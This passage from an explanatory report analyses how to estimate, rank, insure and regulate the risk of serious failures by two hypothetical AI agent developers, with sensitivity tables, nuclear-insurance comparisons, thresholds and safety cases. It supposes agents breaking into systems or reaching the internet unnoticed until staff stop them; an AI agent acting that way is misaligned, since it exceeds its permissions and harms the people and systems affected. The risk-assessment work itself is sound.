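| Central 90% of belief | 0.017 to 0.367 | 0.0004 to 0.393 | 0.022 to 0.172 | 0.026 to 0.350 |
| Chance of a failure next year | 12.6% | 8.9% | 7.8% | 13.3% |

A's estimate is higher than B's with a shape of 0.5 but lower with a shape of 2. The ranking reverses at a shape of 0.74, where the standard deviation is 117 per cent of the mean. An analyst who gives the two shapes equal weight gets 0.110 for A and 0.126 for B. The record is weak evidence about which shape is right, because it raises the weight on a shape of 2 only from 50 to 52 per cent.

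### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and repeats the update.

| Change | A, shape 0.5 | B, shape 0.5 | A, shape 2 | B, shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 0.102 | 0.082 | 0.148 |
| Generic rate of 0.03 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.049 |
| Generic rate of 0.30 | 0.307 | 0.169 | 0.221 | 0.342 |
| Multiplier of 1 for both | 0.214 | 0.071 | 0.136 | 0.091 |
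| Multiplier limits of 1/10 and 10 | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.046 | 0.240 |
| B detects half its failures | 0.141 | 0.129 | 0.082 | 0.159 |
| A's failure falls below $50 million | 0.047 | 0.102 | 0.055 | 0.148 |
| B's undisclosed indicators score 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.091 |

The generic rate has the largest effect on the developers' estimated probabilities of serious failure. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.30 multiplies the estimates by four to nine. Experts could easily disagree that widely about the rate, because this kind of failure has so little history. But the same rate applies to both developers, and changing it never reverses their order in this table.

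The ranking depends mainly on the multiplier range and the shape. If the indicators have no predictive value, both multipliers should be 1, and A is worse whether the shape is 0.5 or 2. If the limits are 1/10 and 10, B is worse with either shape. B becomes worse when the upper limit passes about 1.6 with a shape of 2, or about 4.7 with a shape of 0.5. If the upper limit is between 1.6 and 4.7, an analyst can get either ranking by choosing the shape.

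The definition of a serious failure matters almost as much. Suppose investigators first put the losses from A's failure at $52 million and later revise them to $48 million. A then has no serious failures under the definition, and its estimate falls by a third if the shape is 2 and by two thirds if the shape is 0.5.

Imperfect detection makes the smallest difference here. The victims of a break-in may never trace it to B's agents, and if B's record contains only half its failures, two years without a recorded failure count as one. With a shape of 0.5, that raises B's estimate from 0.102 to 0.129. The correction is small because the two years had not lowered the estimate much. It would matter more after ten years without a recorded failure.

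The ranking can also depend on the unit of exposure. Suppose A runs twice as many agents as a typical developer, B runs half as many, and risk is proportional to the number of agents. A's two years then count as four typical years, and B's two years count as one.

| | A, shape 0.5 | B, shape 0.5 | A, shape 2 | B, shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for a typical number of agents | 0.118 | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.159 |
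| Rate for the developer's own number | 0.237 | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.080 |

With either shape, B is more dangerous for a given amount of activity and A is more likely to have a failure in the coming year. A customer choosing whose agents to run needs the upper row, while an insurer covering everything a developer does for a year needs the lower one.

### Waiting for more data

If B's true rate is 0.173 failures a year, we would have to observe it for about 17 years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At A's starting rate of 0.058, it would take about 52 years. Both companies would be very different organisations long before then.

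The dispute about the ranking would also persist if neither developer had another failure. An analyst who used a shape of 0.5 would always rank A above B, while one who used a shape of 2 would rank B above A for another 33 years.

One failure at B next year would bring them into agreement much sooner. The estimates would be 0.129 for A and 0.255 for B with a shape of 0.5, and 0.080 and 0.206 with a shape of 2. But the probability that B had the higher rate would be only 71 or 86 per cent, depending on the shape.

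### Ranking the developers

Different averages are not enough to rank the two developers, because the analyst's beliefs about their rates overlap. With a shape of 0.5, there is a 67 per cent probability that A's true rate is higher than B's, while with a shape of 2, there is a 70 per cent probability that B's is higher. Even an analyst who had chosen every input correctly would therefore publish the wrong order almost one time in three.

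These estimates could support statements coarser than a ranking, but they can't support a ranking itself. For example, they could support saying that neither developer is clearly safer than the other, or that a third developer with a score of 0.1 and three failures in two years would be clearly worse than both. An analyst who wants to publish a ranking should give the probability that each neighbouring pair is in the right order, and group developers together when that probability is low.

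### Pricing insurance

An insurer doesn't need to know which developer is worse if its premiums cover its claims overall. Suppose it sells each developer a policy that pays $50 million after the first serious failure in the year. The expected claim on each policy is $50 million multiplied by that developer's probability of a serious failure during the year. The insurer would then add expenses and profit to set the premium.

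| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claim, shape 0.5 | $6.3 million | $4.4 million |
| Expected claim, shape 2 | $3.9 million | $6.6 million |

A flat price of $5.5 million each would roughly cover the two developers' expected claims with either shape, although one developer would be paying for part of the other's risk. A wrong generic rate is more dangerous for the insurer because it shifts the estimates for all customers in the same direction. With a shape of 2, changing the generic rate from 0.10 to 0.30 raises the pair's expected claims from $10.5 million to $23 million.

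Publishing documents about the two missing indicators would raise B's score from 0.25 to 0.5 and, with a shape of 2, reduce its expected claim by $2.4 million a year. The insurer should therefore check that the documented practices exist before it gives a discount.

Nuclear insurers have faced a similar lack of data since the 1950s. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sets liability premiums. Serious accidents are too rare for actuarial calculation, so underwriters rely mainly on judgement. They consider the reactor's type, use, size, location and containment, and its operating history, including releases to the environment, abnormal events and performance under regulation. They compare each reactor's performance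 with that of all insured reactors and lower or raise its premium accordingly. Size and location usually affect the premium most, because they determine how much damage an accident could do.

In 2019, the average premium at a site with one reactor was $987,000 for cover of up to $450 million. If every claim used the full limit, that premium would pay for one claim about every 456 years. The premium also has to cover expenses and smaller claims, and ANI can later refund up to 75 per cent of it, so this figure is not ANI's estimate of the probability of an accident. The refunds depend on the whole industry's claims, so most of the adjustment for experience is made at the industry level, where there is the most data.

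The premiums also respond slowly to accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues report that prices rose only modestly after Three Mile Island, and that the Fukushima accident in Japan did not change ANI's premiums or reserves. A strong prior would produce the same behaviour, although judgement and commercial considerations could too.

ANI also inspects the plants. According to ANI's *Engineering* page, its engineers look for risks that should affect underwriting and rating, and work with plant operators to reduce them. *Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology*, a paper from ANI, describes a mainly qualitative process that helps its staff decide where to look. NEIL, a mutual company that insures the plants' own property, aims for every plant to present about the same risk (NEIL, 2020). Its representatives visit plants and call their staff to monitor conditions. If this works,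 the plants differ less in risk, so NEIL has less need for a precise multiplier to measure the differences.

For the largest accidents, the American system almost entirely avoids pricing the risk of individual operators. When claims exceed the $450 million that ANI covers, every reactor's operator has to contribute, up to about $138 million per reactor in 2020. ANI's coverage and these contributions together provided about $13.4 billion. The arrangement also gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of the others.

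Insurers have so far mostly limited their exposure to AI risks instead of pricing differences between developers. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that in 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

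Standard wording followed in January 2026, including a form that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (National Law Review, *The New AI Coverage Fight*). By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, but few had reached customers (Bloomberg Law, *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*). Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere for cover.

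Some insurers do sell cover for AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re insures errors by AI models up to $50 million, and that insurers often price such policies by running simulations to see how often a system makes mistakes. Like the benchmark results in the previous section, these simulations do not measure how well a company controls its model. Bloomberg Law also describes narrow policies, some of which cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude systems the customer cannot explain.

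Shared causes are a further obstacle. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not thousands of related claims after one AI provider's error. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a year, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is below 0.2 per cent. If all the customers use the same model and can only fail together, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of paying $1 billion. The expected total is $10 million in both cases, so the insurer could not tell them apart from each customer's failure rate, even if that rate were accurate.

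Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the registration statement for its share offering. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For smaller losses, insurers could reasonably start collecting claims data by selling a policy with a low limit and a flat price, which needs much less information than a policy priced for each developer.

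### Comparing an estimate with a threshold

A regulator might set a limit of 0.10 serious failures a year for each developer. With a shape of 0.5, both posterior means are above the limit, though B's is only just above it. With a shape of 2, B's mean is still above the limit but A's is below it, so whether A passes depends on the choice of shape. The full distributions are even less helpful for judging whether either developer meets the limit.

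| Probability that the true rate exceeds | A, shape 0.5 | B, shape 0.5 | A, shape 2 | B, shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 a year | 55% | 32% | 29% | 61% |
| 0.50 a year | 1.4% | 2.7% | Below 0.1% | 0.9% |

The estimates are too uncertain to show whether either developer is below a threshold of 0.10, but if the generic rate of 0.10 is about right, it is very unlikely that either exceeds 0.50. A method this uncertain is useful only for thresholds far from the estimate. The regulator must also decide who has the burden of proof. Both developers fail if they have to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are below 0.10, but pass if the regulator has to show with the same confidence that they are above it.

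Other industries use much stricter thresholds. Murray and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence from a clean record alone would take three billion flight hours. An aircraft maker therefore has to build the estimate from the failure rates of parts and the ways they can fail together, but much less is known about how the parts of an AI system fail.

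A threshold for each company also does not limit the total number of failures expected across companies. Nine developers that each averaged 0.10 failures a year would together average 0.9, with a 59 per cent chance of at least one failure in any year if their failures were independent. A regulator who cares about the total should set a limit on it first and then divide that limit between the companies.

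Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers could model their risks, independent experts could audit the models, and regulators could compare the results with thresholds set in advance. They leave the choice of threshold to policymakers, because it depends on how much risk society will accept. They found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combined probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet give comparable guarantees, because nobody fully understands how their models work. For the most severe failures, this is a reason to strictly limit what a system can access, whatever its estimated failure rate.

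### Directing inspections

Mistakes do less harm when a regulator is deciding where to send inspectors. Suppose it has 100 inspection days and divides them between A and B in proportion to their estimated rates. A gets 58 days if the shape is 0.5 and 36 if it is 2. If the regulator gives the two shapes equal weight, A gets 47 days and B gets 53. This split misplaces only about 11 days, whichever shape is closer to the truth.

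The sensitivity table also shows what the inspectors should look for. At B, they should examine the undisclosed practices and find out how many incidents its monitoring would miss. At A, they should find out what caused the failure and whether the correction works. These visits would improve the next estimate, which a higher premium or a lower ranking alone would not.

The NRC directs its inspections in a similar way, but with performance categories instead of a single probability for each plant. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the best of five categories and stayed on the standard programme (NRC, 2026). The other five had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve and received extra inspections. Even the standard programme involves thousands of hours at each reactor, so a plant that the NRC wrongly places in the best category still gets plenty of attention. An AI regulator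 could likewise give every developer a minimum number of inspection days and use the estimates only to allocate the rest.

### The dispute over putting numbers on AI risk

Touzet and colleagues argue that numbers make risks easier to compare with one another and with a technology's benefits. A numerical model also shows which step contributes most to the harm, where more research would help most, and how confident the analyst is. Someone who disagrees with the estimate for B can dispute the multiplier or the zero scores, which are more definite targets than a statement that B's risk is "elevated".

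Numerical forecasts are also easier to refute than verbal ones. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute, while a prediction of ten times as much will look doubtful if annual losses barely change. For serious failures, though, this check is slow. Suppose one forecaster correctly puts the rate at 0.10 a year and another puts it at 0.20. The record would typically take about 98 developer-years, or 11 years of watching nine developers, to favour the correct forecast by 20 to 1. If the forecasters also predicted near misses, and these were ten times as common, the same test would take about a year. An analyst who wants credit for being open to correction should therefore publish forecasts of near misses too.

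The most basic objection is that no comparable track record exists for AI developers. Reference classes from rocketry or nuclear power involve different technology, and the public record of AI incidents is short and uneven. A defender can reply that a regulator who permits an activity, or an insurer who covers it, has to act on some belief about the risk. Scarce data can also be informative. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how common they are. These points justify making an estimate, but its range has to be wide, and nuclear insurers' long reliance on judgement suggests that it may stay wide for decades.

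Rapid change is a harder problem. Suppose the number of agents doubles every six months. If a developer starts with one unit of activity in the first six months, it has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units in the first two years and 16 + 32 = 48 in the third. One failure in the first two years is 0.5 a year, but at the same rate per unit of activity, the developer should expect 3.2 failures in the third year. Measuring exposure in agent runs corrects for this growth, but not for agents becoming more capable or taking on riskier tasks. Attackers also change. Touzet and colleagues observe that a phishing gang's first 100 failed attempts influence its next one, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. Frequent updates and short forecasts reduce these errors, and a forecast for six months is easier to defend than one for ten years.

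A third difficulty is that the next serious failure may be of a kind nobody has thought of. An estimate for a whole organisation handles this somewhat better than a list of scenarios, because it covers outcomes whatever their cause. But the definition used for A and B covers only break-ins by agents, so the estimate would exclude a case where an agent crashed a payment system it had permission to use. The analyst could instead define failure as any incident that costs others $50 million, and ask the experts to include unfamiliar causes. Their answers would then depend even more on guesswork, because changing the definition doesn't provide evidence about unprecedented disasters.

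Lastly, a precise number can make readers more confident than the evidence justifies. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. The usual remedy is to print a range, but readers may remember only the middle of it. For A with a shape of 0.5, "0.141 a year" sounds much more exact than "somewhere between one failure every 60 years and one every three". The second description is better to publish, with the decimals in an appendix for anyone who wants to repeat the calculation.

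These objections rule out using the estimates for A and B as a pass mark or a ranking. They apply less to using numbers to find out why people disagree or to decide what to inspect, because those uses don't require accurate estimates.

### Ranges, ratings and safety cases

An analyst who distrusts a single probability can report the range of estimates that reasonable inputs produce. In the sensitivity table, A's estimates run from 0.026 to 0.307 and B's from 0.043 to 0.342. A decision-maker can act on a range if every value in it leads to the same decision. The ends of these ranges are not confidence limits, because the table changes only one input at a time within each shape, and the analyst chose how far to change it. A range can also be too wide to support any decision, which may accurately reflect the evidence.

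Ordinal ratings put risks into ordered categories such as low, medium and high. They are easy to understand and avoid false precision, such as a distinction between 0.141 and 0.148, but people may interpret "medium" differently unless the analyst defines it. The British government's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues cite, places threats on a grid of likelihood and impact. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues, which uses ten levels of risk and defines each likelihood band by its odds. With bands defined this way, an outsider can check later whether events in each band happened about as often as expected.

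Bands can still separate similar rates and group very different ones. If one band covers 0.01 to 0.10 failures a year and the next covers 0.10 to 1, B's rate of 0.102 falls in the higher band, as would a rate of 0.9, but a rate of 0.099 would fall in the lower one. An assessor can reduce this problem by reporting the probability that the true rate falls in each band. For B with a shape of 2, for instance, the true rate has a 61 per cent chance of being above 0.10.

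A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a failure rate, it gives reasons why a failure should not happen, and a reviewer can challenge each step. In a safety case for its agents, B might argue that they cannot reach the internet, that staff would notice if they did, and that someone could then stop them in time. An engineer deciding whether to switch the agents on would find this more useful than a failure rate.

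However, Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases can't replace risk models, because safety cases do not aim to cover every route to harm or to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. Some researchers have tried to add probabilities to safety cases. Suppose a case rests on ten claims, all of which must be true, and the analyst is 99 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the analyst can be only about 90 per cent sure of the conclusion. If they all depend on the same fact, the analyst can be 99 per cent sure. To be 99 per cent sure of the conclusion when the claims are independent, the analyst would need to be about 99.9 per cent sure of each claim. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difficulty affects their own models.

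| Method | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | Calculating an expected claim | Hides doubt about the inputs |
| Range of probabilities | Checking whether a decision is robust | May be too wide to decide anything |
| Ordinal rating | Sorting many companies quickly | Sharp edges and vague labels |
| Safety case | Deciding whether to allow a particular use | Can leave out routes to harm |

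A regulator could reasonably use several of these methods for the same developer. It could require a safety case before the developer gives its agents access to outside systems, and use a range of failure rates to decide how often to inspect. If a failure occurs that the safety case had ruled out, the regulator should update the range, ask which claim in the safety case was false, and have the case revised.

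### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer with an hour to examine an estimate could use these questions:

- Can someone else reproduce the result from the printed inputs?
- Did the analyst fix the definition of a serious failure before seeing the record? If not, what happens under a stricter and a looser definition?
- Does the unit of exposure suit the decision, and has the amount of activity changed?
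- What is the estimate with a multiplier of 1?
- Does the conclusion survive both a weaker and a stronger prior?
- Did any incident affect both the indicator scores and the count of failures?
- How did the assessor score missing information, and what share of failures would the developer detect and disclose?
- Which other companies could fail at the same time from the same cause?
- Would any value in the reported range change the decision?
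- Has the analyst published a dated forecast, including near misses, that others can score later?
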